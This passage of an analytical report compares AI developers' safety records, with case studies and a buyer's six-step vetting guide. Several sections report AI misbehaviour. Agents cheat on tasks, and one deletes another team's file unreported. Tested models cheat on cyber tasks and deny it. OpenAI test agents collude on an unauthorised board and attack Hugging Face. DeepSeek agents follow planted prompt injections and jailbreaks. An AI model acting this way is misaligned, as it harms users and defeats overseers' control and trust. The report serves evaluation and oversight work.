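DeepSeek and Mistral are smaller developers, but xAI, as part of SpaceX, has far more money than either. Z.ai, a Chinese start-up, and Alibaba Cloud, part of one of China's largest technology companies, ranked between Meta in fourth place and xAI in seventh. Small companies did worse on the whole, but at least one, Z.ai, ranked above a much richer rival.

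The grades reflect attitudes as well as practices. The panel criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI, and Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving the most serious risks to Chinese regulators. These are fair concerns, but they don't show whether a company finishes its tests before a launch. The grades for risk assessment are more relevant to that question, and the Future of Life Institute lists four Fs among the nine companies and no grade above a C+.

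Researchers at Stanford and other universities measure openness instead. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including how a company built its model, what risks the model carries and how people use it. The average was 40 out of 100, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls a significant fall from the year before. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies not scored before.

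Company size predicted these scores poorly. Aigazine's *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops* reports that IBM came first with 95 and that Writer, a start-up that sells AI tools to businesses, came second with 72. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the small image-generation company Midjourney and the much larger xAI tied for last with 14. Neither shared any information about its models' risks or what it does to reduce them.

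Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 companies. Seven wrote their own transparency reports, including the start-ups Writer and AI21 Labs. The researchers had to write the reports for the other six, which included Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Lack of staff is therefore a weaker excuse for not reporting than it first appears, at least for start-ups with enough money to train their own models.

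A company can also be very open and still show little evidence of safety work. IBM ranked first for transparency, with a score of 95, but Wang and colleagues had earlier given it zero for red-teaming, for the security of its weights and for rewarding outsiders who report faults. The two studies looked at different versions of IBM's models, about a year apart, so IBM may have improved in between. Even so, a buyer who saw only the transparency score could easily overestimate how much IBM had disclosed about its safety tests. Anthropic, by contrast, ranked first for safety but did not write its own transparency report.

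### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies and research organisations made a more specific promise, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework that sets out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models' risks below that level. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not do this. According to the law firm Freshfields, the details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. This promise is useful for comparing companies because it covers the power to delay, which the 2023 commitments left out, and because anyone can check whether a framework exists.

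METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of the results. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that 12 of the 20 signers had published a framework and six had not. IBM had only summarised its existing rules, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Sorting the signers by type shows a clear difference:

| Type of signer | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published nothing |
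|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies and the richest AI labs (11) | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Start-ups (7) | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Organisations based in Abu Dhabi (2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two start-ups that published were Cohere and Magic, which builds AI for programmers. The five that had not were 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral and Zhipu. METR's list is undated, so some of them may have published since. Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and Mistral probably hadn't by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Zhipu and was still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

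This is the strongest evidence in any of the scorecards that smaller developers follow through less often, but seven start-ups is a very small sample. Three of the five that published nothing are Chinese, so nationality may matter as much as size. Inflection is also an unusual case, because Microsoft had hired two of its founders and most of its staff two months before the summit. The resources needed to write the document are unlikely to explain the difference, since Cohere and Magic each wrote one.

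xAI published a safety framework but still failed the Future of Life Institute's index. The panel found no procedure connecting the danger levels in the framework to xAI's decisions about releasing a model, so a model could cross one of those levels and still be released.

### How often AI agents cheat

The security start-up Gray Swan tests the models directly and does not use company documents. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs or deleting files. It cheats when it fools whatever is scoring its work, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose, or does something it should not do along the way.

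Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams of programmers. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, with five attempts at each version, and measured how often the agent cheated. The seven best models were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of attempts. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that the two worst results were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. xAI and Google had both signed the 2026 Accord two months earlier.

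Smaller developers did badly too. Open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, as were models from Nvidia, another signatory of the Accord. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst as a group.

These numbers measure how a model behaves, which depends only partly on the company's diligence. Google produced three models under one set of safety policies, and they cheated at very different rates. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of attempts, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The models differ in age, price and training, any of which could explain part of the gap.

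Judging Google's diligence from these results would require knowing whether the company measured the cheating before it released Gemini 3.8 Flash, and what it decided to do about it. A good score might be luck, and a company with a bad score might have found the problem and restricted what the model can do. The Accord is unlikely to have affected the results, since its first deadlines fall at the end of December.

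A good score also depends on the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested in July 2026 cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

The results are still useful to a company choosing a model to run its software or handle its files, which has good reason to care how often the model cheats, whatever the cause. An application company that builds on Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on that behaviour however careful it is, and needs to test for it.

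### Size, signing and individual companies

Smaller developers look somewhat worse than the leading large companies in most of these comparisons, but much less so beside large companies in general. Outside the Frontier Model Forum, the start-ups scored within a few points of companies many times their size, and xAI did as badly as small companies on both of the newer indexes. The best performers' scores may reflect their size less than how long they have worked on frontier models and faced questions about them. OpenAI and Anthropic came first and second in Wang and colleagues' scoring, though they had far fewer employees than Apple or IBM at the time.

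The smaller companies in these scorecards are also unusual because most train their own models and are well known enough for a government or a university to notice them. The scorecards include no start-up that only adapts other companies' models, and almost none that only sells products built on them. These two kinds of firm make up most of the smaller developers, so someone judging a legal assistant or a retrained version of Llama can learn very little from the average scores.

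The evidence about signing is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, so their results offer no comparison with companies that had not, and nobody had scored the 16 before they signed. The Future of Life Institute's index includes both groups. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all covered by the 2023 commitments, took the top four places, above the five companies that had not signed.

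The commitments may have improved the signers' conduct, but there are other explanations. Companies that were already careful may have been more willing to sign. The White House also approached leading companies based mainly in the United States, while four of the five non-signers are Chinese or French. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July signers scored highly because their business practices already fitted the promises better.

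Companies of the same size often differ more than large and small companies do on average. Two small companies, Writer and Midjourney, scored 72 and 14 for transparency. Among large companies that signed the 2023 commitments, IBM scored 53% and Apple 13%. Stanford HAI's researchers concluded that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, and less on industry-wide incentives.

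None of the scorecards records what a company did when a test was unfinished and a rival had just launched. The nearest evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which found that the four companies with the highest grades in its index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach a danger limit. Some of them now make pausing depend on what their competitors do.

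## Cases of smaller developers that released early or held back

Individual cases can show how a company behaved when it had a reason to hurry, which scorecards leave out. For each case, this section covers the commercial pressure documents show, the safety step the company skipped or took, what followed, and what the company then changed. Motives need the most care, because a founder's recorded words or a chief executive's declaration to a court is much better evidence than an opponent's claim in a lawsuit or a critic's guess.

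### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play celebrities, historical figures, cartoon animals and other characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it in 2021 after leaving Google, where they had worked on a conversational model called LaMDA. Lawyers for families who later sued say the two left because Google refused to release a chatbot they had built, according to Fortune (2026).

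Shazeer explained the refusal in an April 2023 interview quoted in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). He guessed that large companies weigh the risks against the possible gains, and said that at a start-up "you can kind of just move faster". The plan was to build the product and "launch as fast as we can".

This is unusually direct evidence of a motive. It is also close to a fair test of the effect of company size, because the same people had similar technology at two companies, and the large one held it back while the small one released it. But Google held back only until March 2023, when it opened its own LaMDA chatbot, Bard, to the public, less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT and six months after Character.AI's launch.

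Character.AI opened on the web in September 2022 and as a phone app in May 2023. Until late 2025 it accepted whatever birth date a user typed in, so a child could get an adult account by lying. An age check is the clearest safety step the company skipped. Kentucky also alleges in a lawsuit that the founders launched before finishing safety work they had called for in a February 2022 paper on LaMDA, and that they knowingly put growth ahead of children's safety. The Information's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning* reports that employees worried about the products' effect on children, but this isn't evidence of what managers decided.

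Juliana Peralta, aged 13, died by suicide in November 2023, and Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024. Both had used the Character.AI app heavily. Sewell's mother sued in October 2024 and Juliana's parents in September 2025. Character.AI and Google settled the Setzer case in January 2026 (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). Google denies any part in developing Character.AI's products. Because of the settlement, no court will decide in that case whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death or what the company knew.

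The company did change its product, in steps that the Kentucky Attorney General sets out with dates and criticisms:

| Date | What Character.AI announced | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024, the day Sewell's mother sued | A helpline notice for users who mention suicide, a model adjusted for minors and a reminder after an hour's use | The company still took a user's word for their age |
| December 2024 | Minors could use only characters that staff had reviewed | A false birth date still gave a child the adult version |
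| March 2025 | Parents could see how long a child spent on the app, and with which characters | Parents could not see the chats, and a child could cut them off by changing an email address |
| October 2025 | An end to open-ended chat for under-18s by late November, with new age checks | Researchers working with the television programme *60 Minutes* still got in with a false age |

The first of these announcements came more than two years after the launch. Character.AI may already have been working on those changes when the lawsuit arrived, since it probably could not have built them all in a day. But it took another year, and faced several more lawsuits, before adopting the one measure that addressed the basic problem of children having open-ended conversations with the chatbots.

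The earlier measures also seem to have worked poorly. Kentucky filed an unredacted version of its complaint in October 2026, and Horwitz reports that it describes 2025 conversations in which chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. It isn't clear how those conversations came about, so they can't show how often an ordinary user would get such a reply.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures from his court declaration. In 2024 the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing, while its total revenue never rose above $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9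 million a month.

Character.ai told the court that legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them, as Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. Carelessness about children therefore only partly explains the company's failure, and a founder who reads the filings could conclude that its mistake was spending too much on computing.

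The figures also don't cover the launch in 2022, because they begin in 2024. They do show that the company was losing a lot of money while it decided how far to restrict teenagers. Any effect of the losses on those decisions is an inference, and it could have gone either way. Teenagers added to the user numbers that investors look at, but every free user also added to computing costs.

The company cut costs partly by adapting open-weights models instead of developing its own. It made this change, which calls for a new round of tests, while families and regulators were pressing it on safety.

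Character.AI's bankruptcy is also an example of a company with too little money to pay for the harm it may have done. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. It filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had bid just over $32 million for the platform, and that Disney would pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of its intellectual property. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the platform bid at $24.7 million. Anyone who still has a claim against the company will have to share what is left with its other creditors.

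Google rehired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in August 2024, two months before the Setzer lawsuit, as part of a $2.7 billion deal that also licensed some of the company's technology. Kentucky is suing both founders personally as well as the company, which matters more now that the company has so little money.

The sale puts Character.AI's safety changes in doubt. Forty state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Character.AI replies that no under-18 accounts will pass to the buyer, and that the buyer is committed to keeping its safety standards. The court planned to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Customers and regulators who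 rely on a small company's voluntary safety practices also depend on any future buyer to keep them.

### Replika

Luka, a San Francisco company, released its AI companion app Replika to the public in 2017, long before most AI companies had written safety policies. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. The app asked new users for their name, email address and gender but did not check their age, and the Garante found that it gave replies unsuitable for children.

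The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, and had no age checks at the time of the 2023 order even though it claimed to exclude minors. Luka later added checks, but the Garante found them inadequate.

Age checks slow sign-up and turn some customers away, so critics can reasonably infer a commercial motive for leaving them out. The Garante's case concerned data protection and did not need to prove that motive. Luka's later handling of erotic role-play, which it sold to subscribers, is better evidence of commercial pressure. The company removed the feature in February 2023, many subscribers protested, and in March it restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

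Only existing users got the feature back, and restoring it for adults need not have endangered children if the age checks worked. But the episode shows that pressure can continue after a launch, because taking away a risky feature that people have paid for is harder than never offering it.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. That September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, reported how three DeepSeek models compared with three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model on 19 sets of tests.

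One group of tests measured how easily an outsider could hijack an AI agent. The testers gave an agent an ordinary task and planted malicious instructions in the material it would read. On average, agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran harmful software and gave away passwords.

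Another group tested models using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

The center is part of the US Commerce Department, whose head used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI, so it was not a neutral judge of a Chinese company. Bias could affect which tests it chose and how it described the results, but is unlikely to account for a gap as wide as 94% to 8%. The models' ages might explain some of the gap, since R1-0528 came out in May 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5 in August. However, DeepSeek also released V3.1 in August, and its safeguards were no better, since the center called R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

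There is little evidence that DeepSeek was under commercial pressure. Its money came from a hedge fund run by its founder, so it did not have to impress outside investors with the launch of R1. Reuters reported in February 2025, citing people familiar with the company, that DeepSeek was hurrying to release its next major model. The report does not show that DeepSeek cut any test short.

DeepSeek's original paper on R1 gave detailed results for mathematics and programming but no tests of whether the model would help with weapons or cyberattacks. The version that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025 included a safety assessment, but it came too late to affect the decision to publish the weights eight months earlier. DeepSeek is a weak example of a company giving in to pressure, because the evidence fits a company that gave safeguards a low priority at least as well as one that ran out of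 time.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the removal reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The company's previous model had scored 33%.

Moonshot's filtering doubled the share of hacking tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor. The released model was 48 percentage points better at hacking than its predecessor, compared with 57.5 points for the unfiltered version, so an attacker would still much prefer it to the old one.

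Filtering training data is a sensible choice for a company that publishes its weights, because teaching a model knowledge it never had is harder than training away its refusals. An attacker must find the missing material and train the model on it, which a capable attacker may be able to do.

Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weights models on a general index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot kept its place among its closest rivals despite giving up some of the model's hacking skill, so this set the company back less than the three-month delay in the earlier example would have.

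The pressure on Moonshot is mostly inferred. It competes with Alibaba, DeepSeek and others that release strong models every few months. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot therefore has good reason to make each release as strong as it can, so its decision to weaken one of them is more impressive.

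This was only one decision by Moonshot, and it concerned only cyberattacks. The company's models were among the worst in Gray Swan's tests of how often AI agents cheat, so a buyer should not assume it has been as careful about other dangers.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build only one product, a safe AI system far more capable than people, and to sell nothing before it was ready. They said this would keep their work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

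Investors accepted the plan. The company raised $1 billion within three months, and by April 2025 they valued it at $32 billion. This shows that a young company doesn't always have to launch something to get its next round of funding. Other companies would find this hard to copy, though, because few founders have Sutskever's reputation. The company also has no revenue, and its investors will eventually want some.

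By November 2025 the company had released no model and published almost nothing about its research. In an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change, because the work could take a long time and he saw value in letting people see powerful AI before the work was finished. Those are respectable reasons to release something earlier, but they also show that the founders can revise a promise to wait, since nobody outside the company can hold them to it.

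Safe Superintelligence has shown that a start-up can raise money without a product. It has not yet shown that it would hold back a finished one, because it has nothing ready to sell and so has not had to choose between finishing a test and meeting a launch date. It also says little publicly, so outsiders have little evidence about its other safety practices, such as how well it protects its weights.

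### OpenAI and xAI

Large companies have had failures just as serious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR's independent investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

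The evidence that OpenAI was in a hurry and skipped security checks is a New York Times report that Duball relayed, which is stronger than a critic's guess but weaker than a document the company has given to a court. OpenAI paused model training afterwards, and California sued it in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. OpenAI had not released anything early. The harm came from the testing itself, so a regulator who only asks whether a company tested its model would miss it.

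In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. It published the instructions and promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

Two months later Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update that had been active for 16 hours. Critics linked the posts to Elon Musk's wish for a less politically correct chatbot. xAI's explanation partly supports this, because the update included an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the worst posts and did not publish a safety report on it until August. The timing suggests pressure to release,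 but it does not prove that anyone skipped a test to meet the launch date.

Character.AI and xAI both announced fixes after public failures and then had similar failures again, although xAI was far richer. Money made more difference to how companies coped with the consequences. OpenAI could pause training and still sell other products, and it can afford to defend a lawsuit from California. Character.AI was already losing millions of dollars a month, and its legal troubles helped push it into a sale.

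### Failures become news and quiet delays do not

These cases don't show how often smaller developers release early, because they are not a random sample. Reporters usually don't cover a company that finds a fault in testing and launches a month late. The company may also have reason to keep quiet, since customers could take the delay as a sign that the product is bad.

Counting news stories cannot show whether a tenth or half of smaller developers launch before finishing their safety tests. Suppose 1,000 of them each reach a launch date with a test unfinished. One hundred launch anyway, and 5% of those launches do enough harm to make the news. The other 900 wait, and three of them announce it. The public hears about five reckless companies and three careful ones, though 90% waited. The same five stories would appear if 500 had launched early and 1% of those launches had done newsworthy harm.

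The kind of product also affects what becomes public. Replika and Character.AI sold chatbots to consumers, so users' families and regulators could complain openly. If an application company's product leaks a bank's files, the bank may prefer to settle privately. The cases of restraint have a different bias. Moonshot and Safe Superintelligence are known for restraint largely because they announced it themselves, and such announcements are also good advertising.

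Evidence about motives is uneven for a similar reason. Character.AI's finances became public because it went bankrupt, and state investigators got access to its internal records because children had been harmed. A careful company rarely has to hand over such records, so outsiders see much less of how it made its decisions. A fairer study would choose a group of companies before anyone knew how their launches would turn out, then examine the records of every launch.

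## How to judge whether one company will keep its safety practices

Buyers, investors and regulators can often see a company's unpublished records and question the people who ran its tests, because the company wants their contract, investment or approval. A sensible inquiry has six steps. The first four take time but little money, and may settle the matter before anyone pays for testing.

### Step 1: Work out what the product could do at worst

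Judging a company requires knowing whether it is a model trainer, a model adapter or an application company for the product in question, as well as the model's exact name and version. An application company's own tests cover only part of the risk. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

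Then write down the worst realistic outcome, including who would get hurt and whether anyone could undo the damage. The same paper sorts risks into four groups that make a usable checklist:

- deliberate misuse, such as a cyberattack;
- behaviour that nobody intended, such as deleting important files;
- theft of data or model weights;
- harm that grows out of people's dealings with the system, such as emotional dependence or self-harm.

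The researchers compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The only incidents the list did not cover involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or caused no great harm. A buyer who thought only about hackers would have overlooked the dangers of Character.AI, which belong mostly to the fourth group.

The worse the possible outcome, the more effort the other steps deserve. An afternoon of inquiry may be enough for a tool that suggests headlines for an editor to approve. A product that can send email, move money or change medical records needs all six steps. If a company plans to publish the weights of a strong model, the inquiry has to finish before the release.

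### Step 2: Mark the promises that someone could catch the company breaking

A company can't break a promise to "take safety seriously", because the promise is too vague for anything to count as breaking it. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and 57 colleagues (2020) asked AI developers to make verifiable claims instead, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and that people can test against evidence. They had seen many technology companies adopt ethical principles that outsiders could not check. They wrote that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the laws, technology and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of its publicity.

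Most cheap promises have a checkable version:

| Cheap promise | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| We test our products thoroughly. | An outside firm attacks the final version of each release for ten working days, and customers get its report. |
| We will delay a launch if we need to. | No version launches with a serious fault unless a named director signs an exception, which customers receive within five days. |
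| We are open about incidents. | Customers hear about any incident involving their data within 72 hours. |

An evaluator can list every promise about safety in the company's contracts, policies and publicity, and mark those that carry a penalty or have an outside witness. A promise needs both to be reliable. The 2026 Accord's promise to hire auditors has witnesses but no penalty. A penalty without a witness is no better, because the company faces it only if someone finds out that the promise was broken.

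The penalty also has to outweigh what the owners gain by launching early. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to wait for its tests, the expected gain was $28 million, so a $1 million penalty would not have stopped the owners, but losing a customer whose name impresses investors might have.

The 2020 report acknowledged that nobody can verify some important claims, and that developers also need a reason to act in the public interest. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that AI companies still don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra is writing about the danger of people losing control of very capable AI, a danger researchers have no settled way to measure. A hospital buying an appointment assistant can check a developer's claims more easily, because a tester can see whether the assistant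 leaks a patient's letter.

### Step 3: Ask for documents dated before the launch

It helps to ask the company for its test plan, test reports, red-teaming results and a list of the faults that remained on launch day, with the name of whoever accepted them. These should all date from before the launch, because even an accurate report written afterwards can't have influenced the decision to release.

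The next step is to compare the dates and version numbers. If a company finished its final version on a Monday, launched it that Thursday and says that outsiders red-teamed the product for ten days before launch, they must have tested an earlier version. This matters little if the company only corrected spelling afterwards, but a great deal if it added the ability to send email.

Comparing the plan with the reports will show whether the company dropped any tests. Brundage and colleagues (2026) warn that safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their work or approve a product early so that it launches on time. The people who ran the tests will know whether this happened, and may speak more freely without their manager in the room.

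Another step is to ask about a launch that the company postponed because of a test result. Such delays are the best evidence of how the company behaves when waiting is expensive, and emails and task lists record them. A company that has launched ten versions and never found a serious fault probably isn't looking hard. A company on its first product may have no such history, so the later steps count for more.

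Small companies often have little safety documentation, and that alone is no reason to reject them. Two pages of notes, with dates, from an outsider who tried to break the final version are better evidence than a polished 60-page safety report. The security blog RockCyber advises buyers to grade evidence by the assessor's independence and depth of access, and to ignore its length.

### What standards and certificates establish

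When a buyer asks for test reports, some companies offer a certificate or mention a well-known standard instead. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide to governing AI work and to mapping, measuring and managing its risks. It has no pass mark, and NIST does not certify companies against it. "Aligned with NIST" therefore means only that a company believes it follows the guide. A buyer can learn more by asking what the company measured and what it found.

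Outside bodies can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023. The standard requires a management system with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. Auditors first read the company's documents and then check whether it does what they describe.

A certificate is good evidence that someone at the company is responsible for AI risk and that an outsider has examined its procedures, but it does not show that a particular model passed a safety test or that the company would postpone a launch if the model failed. The consultancy KPMG tells growing companies that certification can reduce uncertainty when investors and large customers examine them, which is a fair claim about their procedures.

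An ISO 42001 certificate may not cover the product a company sells. CertBetter's *ISO 42001 Cost* describes a manufacturer in Perth, Australia, that certified only the AI system it uses to predict when machines will need maintenance.

Most published prices come from firms that sell certification services, software or advice. Vanta's *Preparing for ISO 42001 certification* gives the lowest estimate for a first audit, and the consultancy Elevate Consult reports higher quotes from the certification bodies Schellman, BSI and DNV.

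| What the company pays for | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First certification audit | $7,000–$20,000 | Vanta |
| First audit by Schellman | $20,000–$40,000 | Elevate Consult |
| First audit by BSI or DNV | $25,000–$50,000 | Elevate Consult |
| All the work for a first certificate, with 50–200 employees | $85,000–$150,000 | Elevate Consult |
| Follow-up audit each year | $8,000–$15,000 | Elevate Consult |
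| Audit of the Perth company's one system | $18,000, probably Australian | CertBetter |

A small company could therefore get its first certificate without delaying a launch, for roughly a tenth of the $1 million that safety tests cost in the earlier example. A company in a hurry may be tempted to get the certificate instead of running the tests.

### Step 4: Find out who can stop a launch and how long the money will last

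An evaluator can find out who has the power to stop a launch and ask that person when they last did. The evaluator can then check who can overrule that person and whether anyone outside management would hear about it. At a 15-person start-up, the founder may hold all of this power without any bad faith, and would then decide whether to finish the tests while also having to find the money. A small company can copy the Accord's board committee cheaply by giving one outside director the test results before each launch and the right to demand a delay.

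Dividing a company's cash by its monthly spending minus its monthly income gives the number of months until its money runs out. A company with $6 million that spends $900,000 a month and takes in $300,000 has ten months left. If a funding round takes six months, the company has to start raising money within four months. A launch planned for that period is the most likely to go ahead with tests unfinished.

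An investor can usually see the company's accounts, and a regulator may have the power to demand them. A buyer can ask, under a confidentiality agreement, how many months the company's cash will last. Many private companies will refuse to answer, and the buyer should then write the contract as if the company were short of money. A company with plenty of cash may still neglect safety, as xAI's repeated failures show.

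### Step 5: Test the product independently

The buyer should choose and pay the tester. Brundage and colleagues (2026) point to Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients for most of their income. The buyer should also set the test's scope, using the worst outcomes from the first step. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) reports that its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

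Outside assessment of AI is still young. Brundage and colleagues (2026) report that at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and typically examined a system once instead of following its changes. A few evaluators now have far more access, but at the largest companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR would get access like an employee's. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but objected that they fell short of the employee-level access Sam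 Altman had pledged.

Few smaller developers will attract evaluators of this kind, but many buyers can manage without them. With ordinary access, a buyer can learn a lot about an application company's product by trying it with their own documents, tools and permissions. Ordinary access is less adequate for judging a new model that might help someone make a weapon, because that ability may not show up in ordinary use.

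The quality of the tester is harder to judge. Desai (2026), who heads a company that sells such assessments, rightly asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues (2026) recommend an accreditation scheme and a body to supervise auditors. A buyer can meanwhile ask a tester for examples of serious faults it has found in similar products.

Evaluators' prices are hard to find because their contracts are usually confidential. A buyer can roughly estimate the price from the number of trials, though designing good attacks costs extra. If each trial uses 50 cents of computing and a person takes three minutes to check the result, 300 trials require $150 of computing and 15 hours of checking, while 3,000 require $1,500 and 150 hours.

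### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a product has a chance p of failing each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set a 95% upper limit on p at the value that would make n trials without a failure only 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

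With 300 test runs and no failures, a company can support a claim that its failure rate is below 1%. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs 3,000 runs with no failures. If one run fails, the company needs about 470 runs in total to support the 1% claim, and if two fail, it needs about 630.

A product whose failure rate is within these limits can still produce many failures. If it fails 0.5% of the time, it has a 22% chance of getting through 300 runs without a fault, but at 20,000 requests a day it would fail about 100 times.

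The trials also have to be independent. If a tester tries ten different attacks 30 times each, the 300 clean results say a good deal about those ten attacks and little about an eleventh. For new attacks of the same general kind, the sample is closer to ten, which gives an upper limit of about 26%. (The 3/n shortcut is slightly too high for so small a sample.)

Passing a test is even weaker evidence of safety against real attackers, because they search for whatever works. If one in every 10,000 possible attacks gets past a product's safeguards, the product has a 97% chance of passing 300 random trials. But an attacker who uses software to make 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of finding a way in, and can then reuse and share it. In 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues designed new attacks against 12 published defences. The original papers had reported almost no successful attacks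 against most of these defences, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

A test result also applies only to the version tested. Brundage and colleagues (2026) warn that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Even after fixing a fault, a company needs to run new trials, because repeating the same 300 attacks mainly shows whether that fault is gone.

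### Step 6: Put the conditions into the contract

The contract should give the buyer three rights that it may not get later, when the company is short of money or has a new owner.

The first is the right to audit. The buyer should be able to see test records once a year and after any serious incident, and to test the product by attacking it or hiring someone to do so. Without written permission, such attacks may violate the product's terms of use.

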